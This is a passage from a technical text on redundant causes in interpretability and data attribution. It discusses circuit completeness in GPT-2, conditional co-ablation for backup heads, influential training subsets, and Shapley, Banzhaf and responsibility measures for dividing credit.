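If a researcher switches off one of the two Curie heads before testing the other, the test detects the second head's effect, because the first can no longer compensate for its loss. Researchers can test any redundant cause this way, by first removing the causes that might hide it or holding them fixed, but it is difficult to know which ones to remove.

### Comparing a circuit and a model under the same ablations

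Wang and colleagues used this idea to check whether their circuit for the IOI task left anything out. They compared $F(C)$, the average logit difference when only circuit $C$ runs, with $F(M)$, the average for the full model. The circuit is faithful if the two are close. For their circuit, $F(C)$ was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56.

Suppose, however, that a model runs two identical circuits in parallel, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either is enough for the answer. $C_1$ alone reproduces the model's behavior, so it is perfectly faithful, yet it leaves out half of what the model used. Wang and colleagues therefore also ask whether the circuit and the model still match after losing the same components. A circuit is complete if

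$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. In the example, let $K$ be all of $C_1$. The circuit then has nothing left and fails, while the model still has $C_2$ and succeeds, and the large difference reveals that something is missing.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. A simpler circuit without the Backup or Negative Name Movers differed from the full model by only 0.1, so it was at least as faithful as the published circuit. But when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or whole groups such as the Name Movers, from both the model and the simpler circuit, the model did much better.

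The published circuit has 26 heads and so about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. The circuit passed when Wang and colleagues chose $K$ at random or used whole groups of heads. When they built $K$ one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets found this way mixed heads from several groups and were hard to interpret. The simpler circuit did about as badly in this search, so including the backups helped only with the easier choices of $K$.

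They used a similar test to check whether each head belonged in the circuit. Removing part of $C_1$ has no effect while $C_2$ is working, so they counted a head as necessary if removing it mattered once some other set of heads had been removed. Every head in the published circuit passed, though removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

### Conditional co-ablation

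The completeness test can show that a circuit lacks something without identifying what. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents a way to find the missing components. The researcher supplies a primary set $S$ of components already known to matter. The method then ablates every other component $u$ twice, once with $S$ in place and once with $S$ removed, and ranks the components by how much their effect grows:

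$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from ablating $u$ in the intact model, and $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the change from ablating $u$ after $S$ has been ablated. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over prompts. A component scores zero if it is irrelevant or matters equally in both conditions, and a dormant backup scores high.

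The paper proves that some backups are undetectable without such a second condition. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it has gone. Let $a_b$ be the activation of a backup, normally 1, and let $w$ be a change in the logits that favors the answer. The output is

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[q + (1 - q)\,a_b\right] w$$

When $q$ is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup does, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient for its activation, $(1-q)w$, is zero. An irrelevant component that doesn't appear in the equation also has no ablation effect and zero gradient, and it can have the same activation. Any score computed from these three measurements is then the same for both components. When $q$ is 0, the bracket equals $a_b$, so ablating the backup removes $w$, while ablating the irrelevant component still does nothing.

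The proof covers only measurements that describe each component separately. A researcher can also measure how components vary together in the intact model. In GPT-2, ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the Name Movers identified the backup heads almost as reliably as conditional co-ablation did.

A second theorem shows why it helps to remove the whole primary set $S$ at once. The resulting change in a component's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with members of $S$, in pairs, triples or larger groups. If a backup becomes active only when all three Name Movers are gone, it can be detected by removing all three together but not by removing them one at a time. Testing each candidate still takes only two ablations.

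### Results on GPT-2 and eight other models

The main test used the three Name Movers as the primary set and checked whether the method ranked the eight documented Backup Name Movers above the other 133 heads. The table gives the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 for a random ranking.

| How heads are ranked | ROC-AUC |
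|---|---|
| Effect of ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model (AtP* with GradDrop) | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablation after removing the Name Movers | 0.758 |
| Similarity to the Name Movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Growth in direct contribution to the logit difference | 0.971 |

The simple measure in the last row did best, but it has an advantage here because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by their direct effects after ablating the Name Movers. The measure also requires knowing the right and wrong answers, which conditional co-ablation does not. To avoid depending on the original labels, the researchers built a second list of five dormant heads, using only attention patterns, copying behavior and direct contributions in the intact model. On this list, the simple measure scored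 0.985, conditional co-ablation 0.983 and ordinary ablation 0.444. Comparing the two conditions seems to matter much more than the exact formula.

The ranking also depends on which heads are removed. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers picked the 16 that most resembled the Name Movers in their depth, the damage their removal caused and the size of the change in output. With each of these as the primary set, the average ROC-AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Rescaling doesn't explain the original ranking either, because holding the normalization factors fixed raised its ROC-AUC to 0.983.

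Joint ablation gives direct evidence of redundancy. The logit difference started at 2.57 and fell by 0.28 with the three Name Movers ablated, by 0.30 with the eight backups ablated, and by 1.30 with both groups ablated. The drops from ablating each of the eleven heads alone add up to only 0.67. Other components must support the answer too, because with all eleven heads ablated, about half the logit difference remained and the model still preferred the right name in 71% of sentences.

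The paper then uses a narrower version of the completeness test, in which $K$ is always the set of Name Movers. It compares how much the logit difference falls when these heads are removed from the circuit with how much it falls when they are removed from the full model. The mismatch was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.24 after adding the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest, only four of which were documented backups. When eight random heads were added instead, the mismatch was 0.50.

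A small mismatch doesn't prove that the added heads are the right ones. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the Name Movers were removed reduced the mismatch further, to 0.18, although only one of the eight was a documented backup. Removing these eight along with the Name Movers also reproduced the effect of removing the documented backups less closely than removing random heads did. A circuit can match the model for one choice of $K$ by accident, so the original definition requires a match for every $K$.

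The researchers also tested eight other models with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters. No one has documented backups for these models, so the primary set was each model's four strongest induction heads, which help it continue repeated sequences. The method selected ten more heads, and removing them did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models, with an average of 6.7 times as much. But AtP* with GradDrop, which uses only the intact model, averaged 6.9 times as much. Damage is also weak evidence that a head is a backup. In GPT-2 small, removing the Name Movers and the eight heads that AtP* selected cut accuracy to 18%, although none of the eight was a documented backup.

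### Choosing what to remove

Conditional co-ablation needs a primary set to start from, and single ablations can't identify one when causes are symmetrically overdetermined. Tracing can identify one if the heads write directly to the output. Wang and colleagues found the Name Movers by measuring their direct contributions, even though ablating all three hardly changed the answer. A researcher could find the Curie heads the same way, then ablate one and test the other. The primary set can be incomplete, since conditional co-ablation still scored 0.94 on the backups with just one Name Mover in the set. Including irrelevant heads does more harm, and adding four of them to the three Name Movers lowered the score to 0.74.

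Without a starting point, the researcher has to search through sets of components, and $n$ components have $2^n$ subsets. Removing a large set may also put the model in a state that no real input would produce. The model may then fail because the remaining components receive meaningless input, even if they could have produced the answer.

Results can also depend on which replacement values the experimenter uses. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found circuits in small image classifiers by replacing everything outside the circuit with its average. Only 33% to 63% of these circuits, depending on the dataset, still matched the model for every replacement value within a realistic range. Conditional co-ablation was more stable, scoring between 0.94 and 0.97 with four kinds of replacement, but it removes only a few heads at a time.

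### Sets that suffice and sets that block

A set of components is sufficient if keeping only those components preserves the behavior, and blocking if removing them stops it. Familiar cases show that the two kinds of set are closely related.

| Arrangement | Smallest sufficient sets | Smallest blocking sets |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads, either of which is enough | Each head | Both heads |
| Two heads that are both needed | Both heads | Each head |
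| Three half-doses of poison | Any two | Any two |
| Twelve heads, of which any five are enough | Any five | Any eight |

In each row, every blocking set shares at least one member with every sufficient set. Otherwise, removing the blocking set would leave a sufficient set in place, and the behavior would continue. For example, any set of eight of the twelve heads shares at least one head with any set of five.

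Blocking a behavior requires breaking every route to it. Hadad and colleagues use the converse relation to find small circuits. They prove that the smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set is a smallest sufficient circuit. Their algorithm lists small blocking sets, then computes the smallest set that shares a member with each of them.

The argument assumes that a sufficient set stays sufficient when other components are added to it. Without that assumption, a blocking set could stop the behavior even if it shares no components with some sufficient set. In the earlier example, circuits A and B each give the right answer when run alone, but the full model needs both to outweigh the rest of its components. If A and B share no components, A is a blocking set that contains no part of B. Head 10.7 and other components that oppose the answer make such cases likely in real models.

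Cancellation can mislead a search in a similar way. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network should output $x_2$. It has one component that computes $x_2$ and two that each compute $x_1$. The network combines the three with exclusive-or, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing any one component gives a wrong output, so a search that removes one component at a time would keep all three. But removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves the output correct, so the component that computes $x_2$ is enough.

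Hadad and colleagues avoid these problems with a stricter test of sufficiency. A circuit passes only if its output stays close to the full model's output for all realistic values of the other components. Adding a component to a passing circuit can't make it fail, because the addition only leaves fewer ways for the rest of the model to vary. The test resembles Beckers's stronger kind of sufficiency, with the other components limited to a specified range of values. The proof assumes that any values the components can take separately can also occur together, which is often untrue when activations are correlated.

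The guarantee requires a lot of computation. Finding one circuit for recognizing handwritten digits took about 12 minutes when the method had to prove that the circuit tolerated a range of replacement values, but a fraction of a second using averages. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification tools can't handle state-of-the-art models. They also searched only for blocking sets of up to three components. This gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit and sometimes finds the exact circuit. In the twelve-head example, such a search would find no blocking set.

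### Algorithms for actual causes

A researcher can use blocking sets to find what would stop a behavior, but not to distinguish overdetermination from preemption. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition makes that distinction possible by also allowing the researcher to hold some variables at their actual values. This enlarges the search to $3^n$ possible assignments of roles for $n$ variables, since each variable can be changed, held fixed or left to respond.

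For 28 variables there are about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ assignments, the largest search that Strobel and colleagues report completing within three minutes for every test case. Their algorithm checks assignments in groups. It chooses which variables to change, leaves the roles of the others undecided, and calculates the range of outputs the network could produce. If the prediction would stay the same throughout that range, the algorithm discards the whole group. If the prediction would always change, it has found a cause. Otherwise it decides the role of one more variable and repeats the calculation.

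The variables are yes-or-no facts about the network's input, such as whether a loan applicant has a high income. The user supplies equations for how these facts affect one another. In a case study of a US food assistance program, treating the facts as independent instead of using such equations more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious.

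Woydt and colleagues present an algorithm for finding every cause of an outcome by working backward from it. For Suzy and Billy, it first calculates which combinations of values are compatible with the bottle staying intact. It then checks whether each choice of variables to change and to hold fixed can reach one of those combinations. They prove that the algorithm reports no false causes, but its running time can grow exponentially, and it is practical for up to 15 variables.

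Urbaniak and colleagues replace the complete search with random sampling of the sets of variables to hold fixed. Sampling can handle larger models, but it can miss a cause that appears only when one of a few possible sets is held fixed. In the worst case, finding such a set takes as long as checking every set.

None of these studies uses attention heads as variables. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small would have about $5 \times 10^{68}$ assignments of roles, which is too many to test. Twelve heads have 531,441, which a researcher could test on a small model if each head has only one replacement value. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* already tested all subsets of 12 neurons, though without holding other neurons at their original values. Which heads count as causes would depend on the 12 chosen, since a backup head left out could still hide a cause.

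### Finding training examples that matter together

For training data, the corresponding problem is to find the smallest set of examples whose removal flips a prediction, or the set of a given size whose removal changes it most. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that testing every set of 10 among 100 examples would take about 200 days at one microsecond per set, and that testing every set of 11 would take 4.5 years. Each test would take far longer than a microsecond if it required retraining a language model.

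The usual shortcut is to estimate each example's influence and remove the examples with the highest scores. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that this can fail even in linear regression with exact estimates of every example's individual effect. One reason is that removing all the copies of a duplicated example always changes the prediction by more than the sum of their separate effects, as with the ten copies in the earlier one-parameter model. Conversely, removing two individually influential examples can change the prediction less than removing just one of them, because the two removals partly cancel.

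Hu and colleagues recommend removing the highest-scoring example, recalculating the scores of the rest, and repeating. This improved the results in linear regression, classification and neural networks. Like conditional co-ablation, this method tests each candidate after removing others, and both can begin with the wrong candidate. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five data points in which the best set of three leaves out the most influential single point, so a search that removes that point first cannot find the best set.

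For one coefficient of a linear regression, they found a fast method that always finds the best set of a given size. Removing a set $S$ lowers the coefficient by exactly

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i}{T - \sum_{i \in S} c_i}$$

where $w_i$ is example $i$'s input value times its prediction error, $c_i$ is its input value squared, and $T$ is the sum of $c_i$ over all the data. The numerator measures how strongly the removed examples were pulling the coefficient up, and the denominator measures how firmly the remaining data hold it in place. Removing duplicates has a large joint effect because it shrinks the denominator.

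The method starts with a guess $\eta$ for the largest possible effect, scores every example by $w_i + \eta c_i$, and selects the top $k$. It then calculates the true effect of removing that set, uses that effect as the new $\eta$, and repeats until the selection stops changing. Each round takes time proportional to the number of examples.

An invented dataset shows the difference this makes. It contains ten near-duplicates, each with $w = 0.09$ and $c = 1$, and ten noisy examples, each with $w = 0.15$ and $c$ close to 0. The remaining data have negative $w$ and bring $T$ to 11. The task is to find the ten examples whose removal lowers the coefficient most.

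| Method | Examples removed | Fall in the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by individual effect | 10 noisy | 0.14 |
| Remove the top example, recalculate, repeat | 4 noisy, 6 duplicates | 0.23 |
| Konrad and Kuschnig's method | 10 duplicates | 0.90 |

Removing one duplicate lowers the coefficient by 0.009 and removing one noisy example lowers it by 0.014, so ranking picks the noisy ones. Recalculating helps, but it uses four of its ten removals before removing any duplicates. The exact method also selects the noisy examples in its first round, where $\eta = 0$. Their effect of 0.14 then becomes the new $\eta$, which raises each duplicate's score to 0.23, above the noisy examples' 0.15.

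This method relies on an exact formula that doesn't exist for neural networks. For models without such a formula, researchers usually search with approximations and check the result by refitting the model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) does this for leaderboards that rank chatbots by people's votes. Across its nine analyses, removing each set of votes that the search identified changed the top-ranked model. Such a change proves that the ranking or prediction depends on the removed set. The search can miss sets, though, so finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

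## Dividing credit among redundant causes

When researchers know which causes together produced a behavior, they may still want to know how much credit each one deserves. A company buying training data needs to know how much to pay each supplier, and an engineer pruning a model needs a ranking of its parts. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which splits an outcome into shares that add up to the whole. Another measure, the degree of responsibility, depends on how close a cause came to being decisive. Redundant causes score above zero on both measures.

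### Shares, responsibility and interaction

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 for games in which players earn a reward together. In attribution, the players are the candidate causes, and $v(S)$ is the outcome when only the candidates in the set $S$ are present. Suppose the candidates join one at a time in a random order. A candidate's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. For a set $N$ of $n$ candidates, it is

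$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, list four requirements that only this formula meets:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the full outcome, $v(N)$.
- Symmetry: two candidates that add the same amount to every set get the same share.
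- Null player: a candidate that never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if an outcome is the sum of two others, each share is the sum of the shares in those two.

In the two-input OR gate, an input adds 1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, so its share is 0.5. In the AND gate it adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its share is again 0.5. The shares are the same whether the inputs are redundant or both needed.

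The degree of responsibility does distinguish them. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define it as

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the candidate. Anything that isn't a cause gets zero. In the OR gate, one input becomes decisive only after the other is switched off, so $k$ is 1 and each input has responsibility 1/2. In the AND gate each input is already decisive, so each has responsibility 1.

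Chockler and Halpern illustrate responsibility with an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's six supporters has responsibility 1. The supporters' Shapley shares are 1/11 in the first election and 1/6 in the second. Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that this measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But responsibilities aren't shares, since those in the 6–5 election add up to 6.

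To recover the structure that Shapley shares hide, researchers can compute an interaction term:

$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

It is negative when two candidates can replace each other, positive when they need each other, and zero when their effects add.

| Measure, for two inputs | OR | AND | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
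| Responsibility of each | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from removing one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 |

*Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) notes that paying suppliers their data's leave-one-out value gives them less than the Shapley value when their data are similar and more when their data complement each other. The table shows the same pattern. For two candidates, subtracting one's Shapley value from the loss caused by removing it gives exactly half the interaction term, so a researcher who has both numbers can tell whether the candidates are redundant or complementary.

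### When only one of the causes acted

The Shapley value depends only on which sets of candidates lead to which outcomes. Late preemption and overdetermination have the same table of outcomes, so Suzy and Billy each get 0.5 even when Billy's rock never touches the bottle. A backup head that was inactive in the original run would get as much credit as the head that wrote the answer, if it could have fully replaced that head.

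Responsibility is based on structural equations, which include the intermediate events. Chockler and Halpern therefore give Billy zero. Suzy's score depends on which hypothetical situations they allow. If they allow Billy's rock to miss even when Suzy doesn't throw, nothing else has to change and her responsibility is 1. If they exclude that situation because Billy's aim is perfect, they have to suppose that he didn't throw, and her responsibility is 1/2. Woydt and colleagues also give Suzy 1/2 and Billy zero, using a later formula of Halpern's that counts the variables held fixed as well as those changed.

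The Shapley value can give the same result if the researcher holds intermediate events at their actual values. With Billy's hit fixed at 0, the outcome depends only on Suzy's throw, so she gets 1 and he gets 0. For attention heads, the researcher freezes the silent backup at its saved output in every run. This requires a record of what each head did, which the outcomes alone don't provide.

Equal shares can also be reasonable when someone doesn't know which cause acted. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. But each of the ten has a "degree of blame" of 1/10, which is the responsibility he should expect to have, given what he knows. A share of 0.5 for each of two heads could mean that both wrote the answer, or that one did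 and the researcher can't tell which.

### Shares for training documents

In the Curie example, ten documents together raise the chance of a correct answer from 0 to 0.999. By symmetry and efficiency, each document's Shapley value is about 0.1. The table compares this with other scores, including the Banzhaf value, which is a candidate's average added contribution when every set of the other candidates gets equal weight.

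| Score | Each document | Sum over ten |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0007 | 0.007 |
| Removal and retraining | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.038 | 0.38 |
| Shapley value | 0.1 | 0.999 |

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed Data Shapley, which applies the Shapley value to training data, with $v(S)$ as the performance of a model trained only on $S$. Computing it exactly requires training a model on every subset, so they estimate it by sampling. They add examples or sources one at a time in a random order, retraining and recording the improvement after each addition. Once performance is close to that of a model trained on the full dataset, they count the remaining contributions in that order as zero. They repeat this with new orders and average the results.

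To test the scores, they searched three datasets for mislabeled examples, inspecting the lowest-valued examples first. This found the errors faster than ranking them by leave-one-out scores, which did reasonably well for a logistic regression model but about as badly as random inspection for the other two models. In another test, they removed patients' records from a disease-prediction dataset, starting with the highest-valued, and found that those records were crucial to the model's accuracy.

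Even with sampling, the method requires a lot of retraining. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this problem in the context of paying contributors to language models. It also asks whether a fiction dataset is worth less if the training data already include another one. Similarity between two datasets lowers the Shapley value of both, regardless of which one the developer added first. But a developer deciding whether to buy the second would care only about what it adds to the first, which may be almost nothing.

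In-Run Data Shapley, introduced in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024), avoids retraining by dividing credit at each training step and adding up the results. Within one small step, the effects of different examples on the loss are nearly additive, so each example's Shapley value is close to its individual effect. The simplest version therefore scores examples much as TracIn does and adds almost nothing to training time. Wang, Mittal and colleagues report that the method made data attribution feasible for foundation model pretraining for the first time.

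In-Run Data Shapley scores one particular model, whereas ordinary Data Shapley scores a training procedure and so gives a document the same value for every model that the procedure could produce. If ten documents teach the same fact, the first few used in training can get most of the credit, as with TracIn. Wang and colleagues point out in their work on the timing of training examples that the developer must choose the evaluation data before training starts, so a person who later wants to know why the model gave a surprising answer would be too late.

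### Fitting a line to random subsets

Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced another approach, datamodels, in 2022. They trained many models on random subsets of the data, fit a linear function that predicts a model's output from which examples were in its training set, and used each example's coefficient as its score. Researchers can reuse the trained models to score the data for any number of queries, but training enough large language models to do this is impractical.

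In the simplest case, each example has an independent 50% chance of being in a subset. The coefficient for example $i$ is then the average output of models trained with it minus the average output of models trained without it:

$$\beta_i = \mathbb{E}[v(S) \mid i \in S] - \mathbb{E}[v(S) \mid i \notin S]$$

With enough models, this equals the Banzhaf value, because every set of the other examples is equally likely in both averages.

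For the ten Curie documents, each coefficient is 0.038. The fitted line predicts that removing one document will lower the chance of a correct answer by 0.038 and that removing all ten will lower it by 0.38, but the true drops are 0.001 and 0.999. The true curve rises steeply and then levels off, so the best straight line through it overstates the effect of the first removal and understates the effect of removing all ten. The line also predicts a chance of 0.76 for a model trained on none of the documents and 1.13 for one trained on all ten.

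Predicting log-odds instead of a probability would at least prevent impossible values like 1.13. Researchers can also add interaction terms for pairs of examples, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples. Even then, estimating what happens without any of the ten documents requires models that saw none of them, and only one random half in 1,024 leaves out all ten. If there were 50 documents, a random half would almost never leave out all of them.

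Varying the size of the subsets is a simpler way to detect redundancy. In the Curie example, each coefficient is about 0.32 if subsets contain a tenth of the data on average, 0.038 if they contain half, and 0.002 if they contain nine tenths. If the examples had additive effects, the coefficient would be the same at every size. A coefficient that falls as the subsets grow therefore suggests that other examples can supply the same information, while one that rises suggests that the example's effect depends on the others. Each size requires training another batch of models.

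A linear fit can also produce Shapley values if it gives the most weight to very small and very large sets. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) describes this method, KernelSHAP, and a faster one that trains a second network to predict the shares. The players in that study are the words of a question and the pieces of an image given to a vision-language model, so the model does not need retraining. For the Curie documents, a line with slope 0.1 would be right with none of the documents or all ten, but wrong in between. With five documents, it predicts a chance of 0.5 instead of 0.97.

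### Shares and interactions among attention heads

For components, $v(S)$ is usually the model's behavior when the experimenter ablates every candidate outside $S$. Testing a set takes one run per prompt instead of a training run, but even a small model has far too many sets of heads to test them all. Researchers must therefore sample sets, restrict the candidates or leave out the higher-order terms.

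*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) applies the last approach to attention heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama. It scores a head by its own contribution plus half of its interaction with each of the other heads, ignoring interactions among three or more. It divides up entropy, a measure of how varied the heads' attention choices are, so the scores don't show which heads produced an answer.

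The approximation is also poor when more than two heads are redundant. Suppose $m$ identical heads each have entropy $H$. Together they also have entropy $H$, so each one's exact Shapley value is $H/m$. The interaction within each pair is $-H$, so the pairwise formula gives

$$H - \frac{(m-1)H}{2} = \frac{(3-m)H}{2}$$

This score is correct for two redundant heads, but it is zero for three and negative for four. A researcher who pruned the lowest-scoring heads could therefore remove all four copies, even though the model may need one of them.

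Interaction scores also become harder to interpret as groups grow. The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's interaction over sets of the other candidates. In an OR gate with $n$ inputs, two inputs interact only when all the others are off, so the index is $-1/(n-1)$. It is $-1$ for two inputs but only about $-0.11$ for ten, so it gets closer to zero as more redundant inputs are added.

A negative score doesn't prove that two features are redundant. As *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) points out, two features can also score below zero because they interfere with each other. The paper therefore tests for redundancy directly. Either feature alone should have nearly the full effect, and the two together should do about as well as the stronger one alone.

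Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that a single number per pair can't represent these possibilities. Their example is a three-input gate that outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are on. If the third input is random, the average output is 1/2 whatever the first two are. Some pairwise indices are therefore zero, and others give each pair a misleading value of $+1/4$ or $-1/4$.

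They instead give each component three scores, based on how much it helps when added to different sets of the others:

- Unique: the smallest gain in any set.
- Redundant: the gain when the component is added alone, minus the smallest gain.
- Synergistic: the largest gain, minus the gain when the component is added alone.

Each input to the two-input OR gate has a redundant score of 1, and its unique and synergistic scores are 0. For the AND gate, the synergistic score is 1 and the other two are 0. For the average, the unique score is 0.5 and the other two are 0.

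Aghilar and colleagues applied this to ten heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, testing all 1,024 subsets on five samples of prompts. The clearest redundancy was between a head that detects repeated words and an induction head. Induction heads and S-Inhibition heads mostly depended on each other. The three Name Movers showed both synergy and redundancy, with pairwise averages of 0.27 and 0.17, each measured with the set of other heads that made it largest.

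The scores for individual heads need more caution. Name Mover 9.6 raised the logit difference by 0.15 when it was the only one of the ten heads switched on. In the worst combination of heads, it lowered the difference by 1.21, so its redundant score is about 1.37. Redundancy can explain at most 0.15 of that score, because a substitute can reduce a head's gain only to zero. The remaining 1.21 comes from harm the head does when some other heads are on, so the score mixes redundancy with interference. Aghilar and colleagues relate the negative value to backup behavior, but 9.6 is one of the main Name Movers. None of the eight documented backups was among the ten heads, so the backups could respond freely in all 1,024 tests.

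### Copies, groups and baselines

A supplier can raise its total Shapley share by submitting copies. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the example of two sellers with identical data, who each get 1/2. If one seller submits a second copy, there are three equal players, and that seller gets 2/3 although the model is no better. In the Curie case, if any one of the ten documents were enough, a publisher that had supplied one could raise its share from 10% to 53% by posting nine more copies.

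Han and colleagues prove that copying data raises a supplier's total credit whenever candidates have diminishing returns, meaning that each adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one. As the number of copies grows, the supplier's total approaches the value its data would have alone. Without diminishing returns, copying can lower the total. In an AND gate, a supplier that duplicates its input makes each copy replaceable, and its total falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

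*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) shows the effect with real data. One party had images of the digits 0 and 8, and another had images of 2 and 8. As the second party added copies of its data, its combined share rose and the first party's fell, even though only the first party had any zeros.

Han and colleagues also show that the Banzhaf value removes the incentive to copy one's own data when returns diminish. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) later used it to value training data. Two identical sellers each get 1/2. If one adds a copy of its data, each of the three datasets gets 1/4, so that seller still gets 1/2 in total. A second copy reduces its total to 3/8. But the other seller's payment falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and then to 1/8, and the payments no longer add up to the value of the model.

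The Banzhaf value also gives credit for copying another person's data. If one owner has all the useful data, that owner's value is 1. If a newcomer submits a copy, each gets 1/2, although the newcomer contributed nothing. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes defending against copying in general as an open problem. Exact matching could remove identical copies first, but it would miss the Curie documents, which state the fact in different words. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) addresses paraphrases and synthetic variants by reconsidering what should count as one unit of data.

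That choice of unit affects shares even when nobody is cheating. Suppose one publisher supplied nine of the Curie documents and another supplied one. If the documents are the players, the second publisher gets 0.1. If the publishers are the players, it gets 0.25, because it comes first in half of the orderings, and its one document alone would give the model a 50% chance of answering correctly. Splitting a company into several smaller suppliers can also change the shares. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* offers a rule under which a group's total doesn't depend on how the other players are grouped. For components, the equivalent choice is whether to divide credit among layers, heads or neurons.

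Shares also depend on how one measures the outcome. If the outcome is whether the chance of a correct answer exceeds 90%, the first publisher's documents are enough alone and the second's document never makes a difference, so the first publisher gets all the credit. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) found that such choices, including how to score very small training sets, substantially changed the payments to most contributors in every dataset it tested. For heads, the shares depend on what replaces an ablated output. Aghilar and colleagues treat that replacement as part of the definition of what they measure.

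Defenders of baselines reply that every explanation compares what happened with some alternative. Yang and colleagues value an explicit baseline because it lets a researcher ask why a model gave one answer instead of another. This is a good reason to state the baseline, but two suppliers who would each gain from a different baseline still need a way to choose one.

### What a share predicts about deletion

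Deleting a document with a Shapley value of 0.1 can have very different effects. If the ten Curie documents are redundant, removing one lowers the chance of a correct answer by 0.001. The drop would be 0.1 if their effects were additive, and 0.999 if the model needed all ten to learn the fact. Someone who asks a developer to delete a document needs to know which case applies, but can't determine that from the document's Shapley value alone.

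Shapley values can still help with larger deletions, because they include how useful an example is when similar examples are absent. In Ghorbani and Zou's test on patients' records, accuracy depended heavily on the records with the highest values. But the values don't guarantee the best group to delete, because each value averages over many sets, most of them unrelated to the planned deletion.

Ghorbani and Zou also used the values to decide which data to add. Accuracy rose faster when they added new patients who resembled high-value ones than when they chose patients by leave-one-out scores.

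Responsibility better indicates how many causes must be removed to change the outcome. If any one of the ten Curie documents is enough to produce the answer, each has responsibility 1/10, and preventing the answer requires removing all ten. If any five of the twelve heads are enough, each has responsibility 1/8, and changing the answer requires removing eight. Chockler and Halpern suggest using responsibility to check a system's fault tolerance. In their example, three states of a program each satisfy a requirement, so each has responsibility 1/3, and the program can lose any two of them and still meet the requirement.

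Responsibility is hard to compute. A candidate's responsibility is above zero only if the candidate is a cause, so finding the exact value is at least as hard as deciding whether the candidate is a cause. Elimelech and colleagues therefore estimate responsibility by sampling, and use the estimates to decide which obstacles to examine first when explaining a simulated car's crash.
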